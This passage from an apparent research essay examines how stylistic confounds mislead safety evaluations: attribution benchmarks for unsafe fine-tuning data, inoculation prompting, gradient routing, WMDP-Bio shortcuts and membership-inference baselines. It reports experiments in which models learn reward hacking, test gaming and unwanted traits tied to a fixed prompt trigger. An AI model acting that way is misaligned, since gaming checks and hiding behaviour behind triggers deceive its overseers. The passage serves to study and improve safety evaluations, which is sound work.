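The fine-tuning set contains 10,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat and between 66 and 97 unsafe ones from ToxicChat, XSTest-response or JailbreakBench. Each method gets 10 to 30 other examples from the same unsafe source and ranks the training examples by their estimated influence on this smaller set. Jiao and colleagues call this the homogeneous setting. As in the warmup evaluation above, the unsafe examples come from one source and nearly everything else from another.

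The heterogeneous setting adds 66 to 121 safe conversations that resemble the unsafe ones because they also contain alarming requests, but in these the assistant refuses. For instance, in one unsafe conversation the user asks how to make people believe that the Rwandan genocide never happened, and the assistant sets out a disinformation campaign. In a safe one, the user asks how to treat women as the Taliban did, and the assistant declines to help.

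The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the precision averaged over the ranks at which unsafe examples appear. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.01 because so few of the examples are unsafe. The table gives each method's average over the three unsafe sources, first in the homogeneous setting and then in the heterogeneous one. Rep-Sim, which Jiao and colleagues count as a simple baseline, compares activations, while the other methods compare gradients, the changes that each example would make to the model's parameters.

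| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep-Sim | 0.672 → 0.498 | 0.759 → 0.597 | 0.989 → 0.585 |
| Grad Dot | 0.522 → 0.326 | 0.550 → 0.302 | 0.371 → 0.234 |
| Grad Sim | 0.584 → 0.466 | 0.686 → 0.510 | 0.567 → 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 → 0.515 | 0.695 → 0.481 | 0.627 → 0.372 |
| DataInf | 0.563 → 0.328 | 0.552 → 0.304 | too costly to run |
| EKFAC | 0.571 → 0.313 | 0.609 → 0.334 | too costly to run |

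Every average fell, by between 0.12 and 0.40. We can judge how bad this is by comparing the scores with what style alone would achieve. A perfect style detector would rank all the unsafe conversations and their safe look-alikes above UltraChat, but in random order among themselves, so its score would be close to the unsafe share of that top group. The next table compares that share with Rep-Sim's scores on the largest model.

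| Unsafe source | Unsafe examples | Safe look-alikes | Expected from style alone | Rep-Sim, homogeneous | Rep-Sim, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 97 | 66 | about 0.60 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| XSTest-response | 66 | 121 | about 0.35 | 0.999 | 0.638 |
| JailbreakBench | 70 | 100 | about 0.41 | 0.980 | 0.514 |

On ToxicChat, a method that had looked nearly perfect did about as well as a pure style detector. It did better on the other two sources, so it must have picked up some difference between unsafe answers and refusals. Three of the gradient methods, Grad Dot, DataInf and EKFAC, did worse on JailbreakBench. On the two small models, all three scored at least 0.999 in the homogeneous setting, but between 0.369 and 0.396 once the look-alikes were present.

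A few scores on single sources rose, however, which confusion with the look-alikes can't explain. For example, Grad Sim on Pythia went from 0.106 to 0.362 on ToxicChat. Adding safe examples can't raise the AUPRC of a fixed ranking, so the ranking must have changed, probably because fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset produced a different model with different gradients.

Jiao and colleagues also report a removal experiment, but only for the homogeneous setting, which is the easier test. They removed the 30 examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how often it gave the most harmful kind of answer. LESS gave the lowest rate in all nine comparisons with three other methods. This result may not carry over to the heterogeneous setting, where a substantial fraction of the examples that attribution methods ranked highest were refusals. Removing those would delete the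 examples that teach the model to refuse.

Scores for classifiers built to detect harmful text fell much less. WildGuard's average fell from 0.827 to 0.817, and Llama Guard 3's from 0.782 to 0.766. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are highly sensitive to stylistic similarity, while the best classifiers are largely unaffected by it. They are probably right about the attribution methods, but the evidence about the classifiers is weaker. All the added look-alikes are safe because the assistant gave a safe answer, often a refusal. Refusals have a distinctive style, so a classifier that treated an opening apology as a sign of safety would do well. WildGuard's developers also created XSTest-response, so that source is not a fully independent test of their classifier. Another classifier, GradSafe, has identical scores in both settings on all three sources, which is odd given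 how many examples were new.

The heterogeneous setting also adds only one of the two missing combinations of harm and style. It includes harmless text in the style of the harmful set, which reveals false alarms. Testing whether the methods miss harm in the standard style would require unsafe conversations that read like UltraChat.

### Behaviour tied to a fixed prompt

A shortcut can also hide harmful behaviour that a model has learned. If all the harmful training examples share a pattern, such as the same opening sentence, the model may show the behaviour only when that pattern is present. A researcher who tests without the pattern then finds little harmful behaviour and may wrongly credit the safety method.

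This problem came up in research on inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues introduced in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). The technique is for training data that teaches something useful along with something unwanted. For example, a set of programming solutions may teach a model to code but also to cheat on the tests that check the code. During training, every prompt includes an instruction to behave in the unwanted way, such as by hard-coding the expected answers. The instruction is removed at test time. The idea is that if the instruction already makes the model cheat, training puts little pressure on the model to cheat by default.

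Wichers and colleagues found that this reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of the useful ability. Irrelevant changes to the training prompts had a much smaller effect, so they concluded that what the instruction asks for matters.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* questions how much of the measured effect of inoculation prompting comes from conditionalization. The post calls a trait conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the model shows the trait substantially more with the pattern than with a diverse set of prompts that lack it. Any fixed text in the training prompts gives the model a pattern to attach its new behaviour to, and the test then removes that pattern.

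To measure this, the study replicated and extended seven set-ups from Wichers and colleagues and a concurrent paper by Tan and colleagues. Each set-up has one trait the model should keep and one it should not. As controls, some runs replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant one, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus or the persona of a perfume designer in New York. The table gives the study's own grades for how strongly the results supported three claims.

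| Set-up | Wanted and unwanted traits | Irrelevant prompts suppress traits | Inoculation prompts suppress both traits | Rephrasing restores the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait distillation | Pairs such as French and playfulness | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | Each trait in turn | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | The advice itself and wider misalignment | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
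| Insecure code | The code itself and wider misalignment | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Gaming stated criteria and wider misalignment | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| MBPP (programming) | Gaming the tests and wider misalignment | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Change My View (debate) | Persuasiveness and toxicity | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits in five of the seven set-ups, and in a few experiments they worked about as well as inoculation prompts. In the Spanish set-up, however, they made the traits carry over better to new kinds of questions. Ordinary prompts could also suppress a trait. In the insecure code set-up, training with the model's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" significantly lowered the measured misalignment.

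The study then replaced the single inoculation prompt with up to several thousand rephrasings. If the model had tied its behaviour to the prompt's exact wording, this should weaken the link. The wanted trait returned in most set-ups. In the French and playfulness experiment, most of the French came back and the playfulness rose only slightly. But in most other set-ups the unwanted trait returned too, and in the reward-hacking set-up rephrasing removed most of the benefit of inoculation.

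The rephrasing result is hard to interpret. The fixed wording may have accounted for much of the benefit, or rephrasing may also weaken the genuine effect of asking for the unwanted behaviour. The study cannot separate these explanations or determine how much of the original benefit comes from conditionalization. It claims only that conditionalization explains part of the benefit in some cases, and that when inoculation prompting works well, it mainly works as intended.

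The experiments have other weaknesses. Each point in the plots comes from a single random seed, so differences between individual prompts may be noise. The models were fairly weak. In the medical, coding and reward-hacking set-ups, the "wanted" trait is bad behaviour and causes the unwanted one, so a method is unlikely to suppress one without affecting the other. The MBPP replication produced no significant misalignment to suppress. In the debate set-up, the untrained model scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness, compared with about 0.08 in the original paper, and training lowered the score instead of raising it as it had in that paper.

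Another problem was that some of the inoculation prompts asked for exactly the behavior in the training data, so the model could fit the data from the start and had almost nothing left to learn. A test would then find little of the unwanted trait because training had hardly changed the model.

### Adding contrast to the training data

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues respond to this problem by changing the training data. Suppose a dataset consists of helpful French answers written entirely in capitals, and every prompt includes the same request for capitals. Nothing in the data shows that the model should still answer in French without that request, or that it should then avoid capitals.

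Stratified inoculation keeps the inoculation prompt on examples that do or might contain the unwanted trait. Examples confidently judged free of it get a mixture of neutral prompts, prompts that state unrelated facts, and prompts that forbid the trait. The prohibitions matter because they resemble the inoculation prompt but are paired with clean answers, which provides the same kind of contrast as an off-diagonal cell.

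Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this in five set-ups with four open models and three seeds per set-up. They measured leakage, the rate at which the unwanted trait appears under prompts that don't request it. In the main experiment, they had 250 distinct clean examples, 5% of a training set of 5,000, and repeated them until they filled 25% of the set. Leakage fell to about the level of a model trained only on clean data, and the model kept more of the wanted trait than with ordinary inoculation.

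With 1% clean data, or 50 distinct examples, repetition still reduced leakage substantially. But it did not reliably help the model keep the wanted trait, which depended more on varied clean examples. With 5% clean data, the results were as good as with many more distinct clean examples.

They also deliberately put some examples in the wrong group. Giving clean examples the inoculation prompt did little damage, but giving contaminated examples an ordinary prompt steadily increased leakage, even though this error changed only a third as many training examples at the same error rate. They therefore advise treating an example as clean only if a classifier is very confident that it is.

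This advice would be less useful if the classifier had learned a shortcut. The errors in the experiment were artificial, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues note that a real classifier's errors may be more structured. A classifier that had learned to detect bluntness would label polite harmful examples clean with very high confidence. Those examples would then receive ordinary prompts and be repeated several times, and the model would learn harmful behaviour in a polite style, which a test on blunt prompts would miss.

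Stratified inoculation also leaves the original trigger in place by design, so a model with low leakage can still show the unwanted trait whenever someone uses the exact inoculation prompt. Pairing some clean answers with that prompt made the trigger less reliable but did not remove it.

### Missed labels in gradient routing

Gradient routing tries more directly to deal with harm that nobody has labelled. Labelled text trains only a designated, removable part of the network. Shilov and colleagues used this general approach in the Spanish experiment, and their variant sorts the training data into three groups.

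| Group | Parameters that training changes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as harmful | Only the designated ones | Collect harmful knowledge in one place |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | Only the others, with the designated ones switched off | Teach the model to work without the designated part |
| Unlabelled | All of them | Use the remaining data normally |

The designated part of the network can be small. In the Spanish experiment, it was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each block. The labelled groups can also be incomplete. Even in the run with perfect labels for Spanish, only a quarter of the English stories were labelled.

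The method's main attraction is that it tolerates missed labels. Nardo (2025) explains in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that once the designated part contains the harmful knowledge, the model can use that part to predict any harmful text left in the unlabelled data. Training on that text then does little to store the same knowledge elsewhere. A filtered model has no such part, so whatever it learns from missed harmful text goes into its general parameters.

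*Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the method, tested this by trying to make a small model with 28 million parameters bad at a subset of children's stories. By Nardo's account, when half of those stories were labelled, routing raised the model's loss on them by about 0.5 and filtering raised it by about 0.3. With a quarter labelled, the increases were about 0.25 for routing and 0.15 for filtering. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish stories that the labels missed mainly updated the designated parameters, and that the share that leaked into the rest of the network shrank as their models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

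A commenter on Nardo's post doubted the mechanism, expecting training to copy the knowledge from the designated part into earlier layers. The commenter gave about a 63% chance that the network would still learn significantly more of the bad behaviour than under filtering. The results on small models are evidence against this, but they don't settle the question for large models.

A more basic doubt is that the missed texts in these experiments look like the labelled ones. According to Nardo, the target subset of the children's stories was defined by the keywords "forest" and "tree", so every missed story contained the same keywords as the labelled ones. The missed Spanish stories came from the same machine-translated collection as the labelled ones. If the designated part responds to surface features of the labelled texts, it will absorb these missed texts too.

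A toy calculation shows why this matters. Let the model's output be *f* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, where *a* is the activation of the designated part and *b* that of the rest of the network. One step of gradient descent on an unlabelled text changes *w*₁ in proportion to *a* and *w*₂ in proportion to *b*. The designated part therefore accounts for this share of the change in output:

*a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

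Suppose the labelled harmful texts were all blunt and the designated part responds mainly to bluntness. A missed blunt text might have *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, so the designated part absorbs 90% of what the model learns from it. For a missed polite text with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, it absorbs only 10%, and deleting the designated part would leave the other 90% in the model. A real network has many layers and is much less tidy, but the amount absorbed probably still depends on how similar a missed text is to the labelled ones.

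The tolerance of missed labels is therefore untested in the case that matters most here, where the missed harmful texts differ in style from the labelled ones. Two results suggest that it may extend somewhat beyond text that resembles the labelled examples. In one experiment that Nardo describes, researchers routed only 20 virology terms, such as "virus" and "RNA". After they deleted the designated part, the model's loss rose by 0.182 on virology text, compared with 0.032 on general text, and it also rose on words that had not been routed. Some knowledge of the topic had evidently ended up in the designated part, although the unrouted words came from the same kind of document as the routed ones.

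In the other experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. A real classifier supplied the labels, so the articles it missed presumably differed from the ones it caught. Routing still gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge, whether the filter removed only biology or also medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. However, routing made training on general knowledge 6% slower.

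This is better evidence than artificially hidden Spanish. But biology has a distinctive vocabulary, and a missed biology article will usually share much of it. The main comparison also uses the overall loss on biology text, which would not show whether the method absorbed the unusual articles less well. A sharper test would label only the blunt harmful texts, then test the final model on the content of the unlabelled polite ones.

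### Shortcuts in the scoring test

Even if the training data has no confounds, the test that scores the final model can contain shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found such a shortcut when they tested whether filtering had removed knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

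O'Brien and colleagues looked for the affected questions by giving three language models only the answer options. The models still chose correctly 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, or about 32% of the test. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so the models were probably using many of the same cues. The researchers removed these questions and kept the other 868 as a robust subset.

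The table gives accuracy on each part of the test for one model trained on unfiltered data and two trained on filtered data. The strong filter used the keyword list alone. The weak filter is the milder version described earlier, which added the classifier in the last stage of training.

| Training data | All questions | Removed questions | Robust subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
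| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

All three models did much better on the removed questions. This fits with the answer options revealing the answers, but knowledge could also be part of the reason. One removed question is about an enzyme that copies influenza's genetic material, and its correct option is a true and fairly complete description of what the enzyme does. A model that knew some virology could pick it out without seeing the question. Removing questions that were easy for three models will also tend to leave harder ones, whether or not the removed questions contained shortcuts.

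The researchers used a second version of the test that gave the model only the question, so it couldn't compare the options. They computed the probability the model assigned to each answer, corrected for length. They excluded 197 questions that make no sense without a list of options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer, which left 1,076. On these, the filtered models scored no better than chance. This is stronger evidence of ignorance than their score on the robust subset, which was still about nine points above chance.

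A scoring test could also produce a false pass if filtering had removed so many multiple-choice questions from the training data that the filtered model scored badly because it was unfamiliar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 extra multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained terms on their keyword list. On the robust subset, the unfiltered model gained 2.07 points and the filtered one 1.96, so the gap of almost ten points between them barely changed. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore does not explain the filtered model's lower score.

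### When a confound causes a false failure

Confounds can also make a good method look bad. The shortcut questions in WMDP-Bio make the weak filter look less effective than it is. The model trained with that filter kept 58% of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy on the full test, but only 49% on the robust subset. The full test partly measures skill at guessing from the answer options, which a biology filter wouldn't be expected to remove. With the strong filter, the figures were 54% and 53%, so the shortcuts made almost no difference.

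O'Brien and colleagues suspect a similar effect in another experiment, which they report as a failure. They added documents containing deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to suppress the model's real knowledge further. Scores on the biology tests often went up instead. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, but they may have made the model familiar enough with the subject to use cues in the answers. If so, the higher scores are weak evidence that the method failed.

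A method can wrongly fail an evaluation when conditionalization affects a useful ability. In the French and playfulness experiment, a fixed inoculation prompt seemed to remove the French along with the playfulness. A researcher checking ordinary performance would have rejected the method. But the model had probably learned French and tied it to the training prompt, since most of the French returned when the prompt's wording was varied.

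Confounded training data can also cause a false failure if the test of ordinary performance contains text in the harmful set's style. Suppose the harmful examples are blunt commands, and the researcher checks ordinary performance on programming tasks, which are often blunt commands too. A method that has learned to detect style instead of harm will damage the model's programming. The researcher may then conclude that the method can't remove harm without ruining the model, when it might have passed with better data. The choice of test set partly determines whether a style shortcut leads to a false pass or a false failure.

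Sometimes a confound helps a weak competitor. Jiao and colleagues found an example in a separate task, where methods trace a fact in a model's output back to the training examples that support it. In an older benchmark for this task, the supporting examples share many words with the fact. With Pythia as the model, BM25, a standard search algorithm that ranks texts by shared words, placed 78% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS placed 17%. On a version of the task that Jiao and colleagues designed to reduce the word overlap, BM25 fell to 31% and LESS reached 50%.

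The older benchmark underrated LESS, even on the benchmark's own data. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest and retrained Pythia. The model still gave the right fact 49% of the time after they removed BM25's picks, but only 37% of the time after they removed LESS's. LESS had found more of the examples that the model depended on, but it scored below BM25, a word-matching algorithm, because the benchmark rewarded matching words.

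## Specifying the audit

An audit measures how well surface features predict the labels and compares the results with limits that the researchers set in advance. It has five steps:

1. List the surface features that might differ between the harmful subset and the standard data.
2. Choose blind baselines to test them.
3. Set a tolerance for each baseline and a sample size large enough to check it.
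4. Write down what will follow from a failure.
5. Run the baselines and report every result.

Researchers should settle the full audit specification before they run the warmup evaluation. If they wait until they know whether a method passed, they can easily dismiss a length AUROC of 0.62 after a pass or blame it for a failure.

### Listing the surface features

This step starts from the final filtered data and a record of where each text came from, who or what wrote it, and how it got its label. It produces a list of features that a program can compute.

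The easiest check is to tabulate source against label. Balancing the classes does not replace this check. *Reflex-Guard* cut 160,583 harmful prompts to 13,000 for training to balance the classes, but each of its sources still had only one label, which the table would have shown. Sources with only one label deserve particular suspicion, since they contributed at least 11 of the 14 shortcut features that Fomin found in his Llama detector.

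The rest of the list should include length, punctuation, formatting, language, the share of questions and commands, and common opening and closing phrases. The editing test for surface features can settle unclear cases. The paraphrasing instruction that Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o in *False Sense of Security* can produce the edits, but someone still has to read the edited requests, because a rewrite can weaken a harmful one.

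The auditor should separately list alarming cues like those Golchin and Wetter counted. These cues are partly evidence of harm, so the auditor should record how common they are in each class without requiring the classes to match.

A list includes only features that somebody thought of, so at least one baseline should search for differences without relying on one.

### What happened in membership inference

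Blind baselines have already changed research on membership inference, the task of working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers test methods for this, called attacks, on members (texts in the training data) and non-members (texts not in it). Developers rarely release a matching set of held-out texts, so researchers usually assembled the non-members later from texts that seemed similar.

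Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets built in this way. For each, they made a simple classifier that never used the language model and compared it with the best published attack.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
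| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all months against one | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

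WikiMIA took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking whether a text's latest date fell before 2023 identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did. A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, identified nearly all of them.

The last two datasets in the table were designed to prevent such problems. The Gutenberg set contained only books first published between 1850 and 1910, for both members and non-members. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the front of its books over the years, for example by replacing links ending in ".htm" with links ending in ".html", and the baseline detected the difference. LAION-MI used a classifier to select captions that were hard to tell apart on average. But its non-member captions came from a translation program that never produced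 certain characters, such as the non-breaking space. None of the most telling characters appeared in more than 0.6% of members, but a search for short character sequences found enough of them to identify 8.9% of members.

The LAION-MI result also shows a weakness of the AUROC. If the captions matched in every other way, catching 8.9% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate would give an AUROC of only about 0.54. An audit should therefore also report how many harmful texts a baseline catches at a low false-alarm rate.

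Some of the margins in the table are too small to mean much, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild some of the datasets because the originals were not public. These problems hardly affect their main point, since any blind score well above chance makes an evaluation hard to interpret. They conclude that the existing evaluations provide no evidence about membership. That is fair, but it does not prove that the attacks detected only dates and file endings, because a high blind score shows only that a model could have used a shortcut. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this distinction for sentence-pair datasets such as SNLI. A classifier given only part of the input scored well on them, but models given the full input often used the rest of it too.

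Later work mostly confirmed the problem. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ran a bag-of-words classifier on eight versions of six datasets and got AUROCs from 0.596 to 0.997. On random splits of the Pile, a public training collection, the same classifier scored between 0.481 and 0.551. They also tested versions of the Pile data from which other researchers had removed non-members that overlapped with the training data. Aggressive removal raised the classifier's AUROC on GitHub code to 0.860, probably because it left mainly unusual files. An audit run before the last cleaning step can therefore miss a confound that the cleaning creates.

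*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the matching problem by taking members from the data a model saw before a certain point in training and non-members from the data it saw afterwards. Because the developers had shuffled the training data, both groups came from the same distribution. Four blind baselines scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks did no better, and none scored significantly above 0.5 on any Pythia model tested.

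Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found in *OLMo-Detect* that a weaker signal can remain in a clean comparison. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. Every blind score was then within 0.02 of 0.50, while the best attack averaged 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the data, the attacks' AUROCs changed by up to 0.42. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised one attack's score by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. Subtracting the blind baseline's score from a method's score therefore does not recover the result that clean data would have given.

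The choice of baseline can also determine the audit's result. *FiMMIA* (2025) ran a similar check with simple summary features and found severe shifts in most of the recent benchmarks it tested, but reported that LAION-MI was mostly unaffected. Das and colleagues had found a clear difference in the same dataset by searching for rare characters in the captions.

### Baselines for text that contains the harm

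In membership inference, the text alone should not reveal the label, so any blind score above chance is a warning. But harmfulness is a property of the text, so a classifier that reads the whole text should separate "Forge a doctor's note" from "Plan a vegetarian menu" even in a perfectly built dataset. We would expect such a classifier to reach an AUROC of 0.99 on both clean and badly confounded data, so the score alone can't distinguish them. There are two ways around this problem.

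One option is to give the baseline only features that can barely express harm, if at all, as the last column here shows.

| Feature family | Examples | How harm could still affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens, sentences, words per sentence | Detailed instructions for something dangerous take space |
| Punctuation | Question marks, exclamation marks, quotation marks | A threat may contain more exclamation marks |
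| Formatting | Lists, headings, capitals, line breaks | Step-by-step instructions are often lists |
| Function words | "the", "of", "you", "could" | "Without" is in "without getting caught" |

This restricted baseline takes a row of counts for each text and produces an AUROC. The classifier should use all the families together, because weak differences add up and some patterns exist only in combination. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no model could detect from part of the input. A safety dataset could have the same problem. Suppose blunt prompts have list answers in the harmful subset and prose answers in the standard data, while polite prompts have the reverse. If blunt and polite prompts are equally common in each set, a baseline given only the prompts or only the answers scores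 0.5, but one given both can score 1.0.

A restricted baseline will mostly miss confounds in topic and vocabulary. For example, if every harmful text is about medicine and every standard text is about cooking, the two sets may well have identical punctuation.

Researchers can also test for confounds with a same-pipeline comparison. They make harmless texts with the process that produced the harmful ones, keeping the same writing model, prompt template, filters and formatting, and changing only the request for harm. They then train a classifier on the full text to distinguish these harmless texts from the standard data. Neither set contains harmful text, so harm can't explain a high score.

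| Comparison | What differs | Expected AUROC if the data is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful subset and standard data | Harm, plus any trace of the pipeline | High |
| Harmless texts from the pipeline and standard data | Any trace of the pipeline | Near 0.5 |
| Harmful subset and harmless texts from the pipeline | Harm | High |

A low score in the last row would suggest that the labels are wrong or that the texts labelled harmful are barely harmful. If people wrote the harmful subset, the equivalent is to ask the same people to write harmless requests under the same instructions. This comparison is often impossible for a downloaded benchmark, because nobody can rerun the process that made it.

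Topic can complicate the result. Harmless texts about locks and pesticides may be easy to separate from standard data about recipes and homework, even if the pipeline leaves no trace in their style. Making two harmless batches helps distinguish topic from style. The first covers the topics of the standard data, so a high score points to style. The second covers the topics of the harmful subset, so if its score is higher than the first's, the difference points to topic.

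Asking a model for harmful text can also change its style. A model told to write something malicious may drop its usual disclaimers, while harmless texts written without such a request would keep them. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) controls for a related problem by comparing text from a generator with secret harmful instructions to text from one with no instructions and text from one with secret friendly instructions. The harmful and friendly generators both have secret instructions, so comparing them holds that factor constant. The same paper shows that an instruction can leak into text through ordinary words. Its classifier could separate answers from generators prompted with an owl and with an eagle, but not after the generators were also told not to mention their animal.

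### The classifier two-sample test

Both kinds of baseline use a classifier to decide whether two sets of text differ. Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test, and *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the idea to Friedman in 2004. In the version in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), the researcher labels the texts in one set 0 and those in the other 1, shuffles them together, and splits them into training and test parts. A classifier learns from the training part to predict which set a text came from. If the two sets come from the same distribution, its accuracy on the test part should be close to 50%.

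Chance alone will move the accuracy a little. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives the approximate distribution when there is no difference:

accuracy ~ N(1/2, 1/(4*n*))

where *n* is the number of test texts. With 100 test texts, the accuracy has to exceed about 58% to be significant at the 5% level, and with 1,000 it has to exceed about 52.6%. The same paper notes that the test is weak on small datasets, partly because it can't use the training texts to measure accuracy, and partly because accuracy is a coarse measure. It treats a text that the classifier barely got right the same as one it got right with great confidence. The AUROC avoids the second problem because it uses the whole ranking. Cross-validation reduces the first, since every text is in the test part once.

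Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide a recent example in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, though they compared training prompts with evaluation prompts, not harmful text with standard data. They had trained models to refuse harmful requests and wanted to show that their three test benchmarks differed from the training set. They turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a linear classifier to predict which set the prompt came from. They repeated the test with a second embedding model.

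| Comparison | AUROC, main embedding | AUROC, second embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Training data against itself | 0.503 | 0.512 |
| Training data against AdvBench | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Training data against SorryBench | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Training data against HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 0.962 |

The top row is the same-distribution reference, for which Kumar and colleagues split the training data in half and ran the same test on the two halves. The scores are close to 0.5, so the procedure itself is unlikely to produce high AUROCs. An auditor can repeat the random split a hundred times to see how much the score varies by chance. This is safer than relying on a formula, because cross-validation folds are not independent.

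Kumar and colleagues wanted a high AUROC, but in an audit it would be a failure. The test also doesn't show why two sets differ. Topic was part of the reason in their case, since malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the evaluation prompts. But the shares Kumar and colleagues report for all twelve categories imply that category alone would separate the pooled evaluation prompts from the training prompts with an AUROC of only about 0.68. Most of the separation must come from finer differences, such as narrower topics or the wording typical of each benchmark.

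A same-distribution reference also can't reveal problems found only between the real classes, such as near-copies of a harmful template that a classifier memorises in training. Das and colleagues checked for a similar effect in BookMIA by putting all of each author's books in either the training set or the test set, and the blind AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. In a safety dataset, all copies of a template should likewise go into the same set. The score from an ordinary random split is also worth reporting, because a warmup evaluation that splits its data randomly lets a method memorise templates in the same way.

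The audit's classifier should also differ from any classifier the researchers used to clean the data. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), an algorithm began with 161,430 harmful prompts and in each round kept the half that a word-based classifier was worst at separating from harmless prompts in the same dataset. That classifier will naturally do badly on the remaining prompts, so its low score is little evidence about other differences. LAION-MI's rare characters remained after a selection of this kind. The check by Shi and colleagues has a milder form of the same weakness, since they chose their members to match the non-members' word frequencies and then tested the match with a classifier that counts words.

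A low score can also mean that the classifier is too weak or had too few examples to learn from. To check for this, the auditor can split the texts at random and add a fixed phrase to a fifth of those on one side and none on the other. A classifier that finds the phrase should score about 0.60, and one that still scores 0.50 is not fit for the audit.

### A length audit with numbers

Suppose the harmful texts average 20 tokens, with a standard deviation of 8, and the standard texts average 60, with a standard deviation of 30. If both lengths are normally distributed, the chance that a random harmful text is shorter than a random standard one is

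AUROC = Φ((60 − 20) / √(8² + 30²)) = Φ(1.29) = 0.90

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A rule that flags everything under 35 tokens would catch 97% of the harmful texts and only 20% of the standard ones. This data needs repair before anyone uses it.

Now suppose the researchers trim the standard texts until they average 22 tokens, with a standard deviation of 8. The AUROC becomes

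Φ((22 − 20) / √(8² + 8²)) = Φ(0.18) = 0.57

The sample size determines whether the audit detects the remaining difference. With *n* texts on each side, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 1/√(6*n*). With 500 texts a side it is 0.018, so an AUROC of 0.57 is almost four standard errors above chance and the audit detects it. A significance test would miss the same AUROC with 50 texts a side, because the standard error rises to 0.058 and 0.57 is only 1.2 standard errors above chance. For 1,000 texts a side the formula gives 0.0129, close to the standard errors of the four baselines in *CheckMIABench*, which were between 0.0127 and 0.0131.

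Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 texts a side, the standard error is 0.004, so an AUROC of 0.51 is statistically significant. In the trimmed data, that would correspond to a difference in average length of about 0.3 tokens, which is too small to matter. An audit that used only a significance test would therefore approve small confounded datasets and reject large ones with almost no confounding. An audit also needs a tolerance, the largest AUROC the researchers will accept.

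One way to choose the tolerance is to work out how much of the warmup result a shortcut could produce. The earlier two-by-two analysis used *D* for the share of harmful texts on which a method acts minus the share of standard texts on which it acts. If *A* is the AUROC of a baseline that makes the best possible use of certain features, a method that relies only on those features can reach at most

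*D* = 2*A* − 1

A tolerance of 0.55 therefore allows up to 10 percentage points. A marker that appears in 10% of the harmful texts and in none of the standard ones would exactly reach this limit. Ten points is tolerable if a method needs a *D* of 80 points to pass, but the tolerance should be much stricter if the expected effect is only 15 points.

The audit should then pass a feature only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its AUROC lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The lower limit matters for single features like length, because a model can learn that harmful texts are shorter as easily as it can learn that they are longer. The table shows what this rule requires.

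| Texts per side | Standard error | Lowest AUROC that is significantly above 0.5 | Highest AUROC that passes | Chance that a perfectly matched feature passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.614 | None | 0% |
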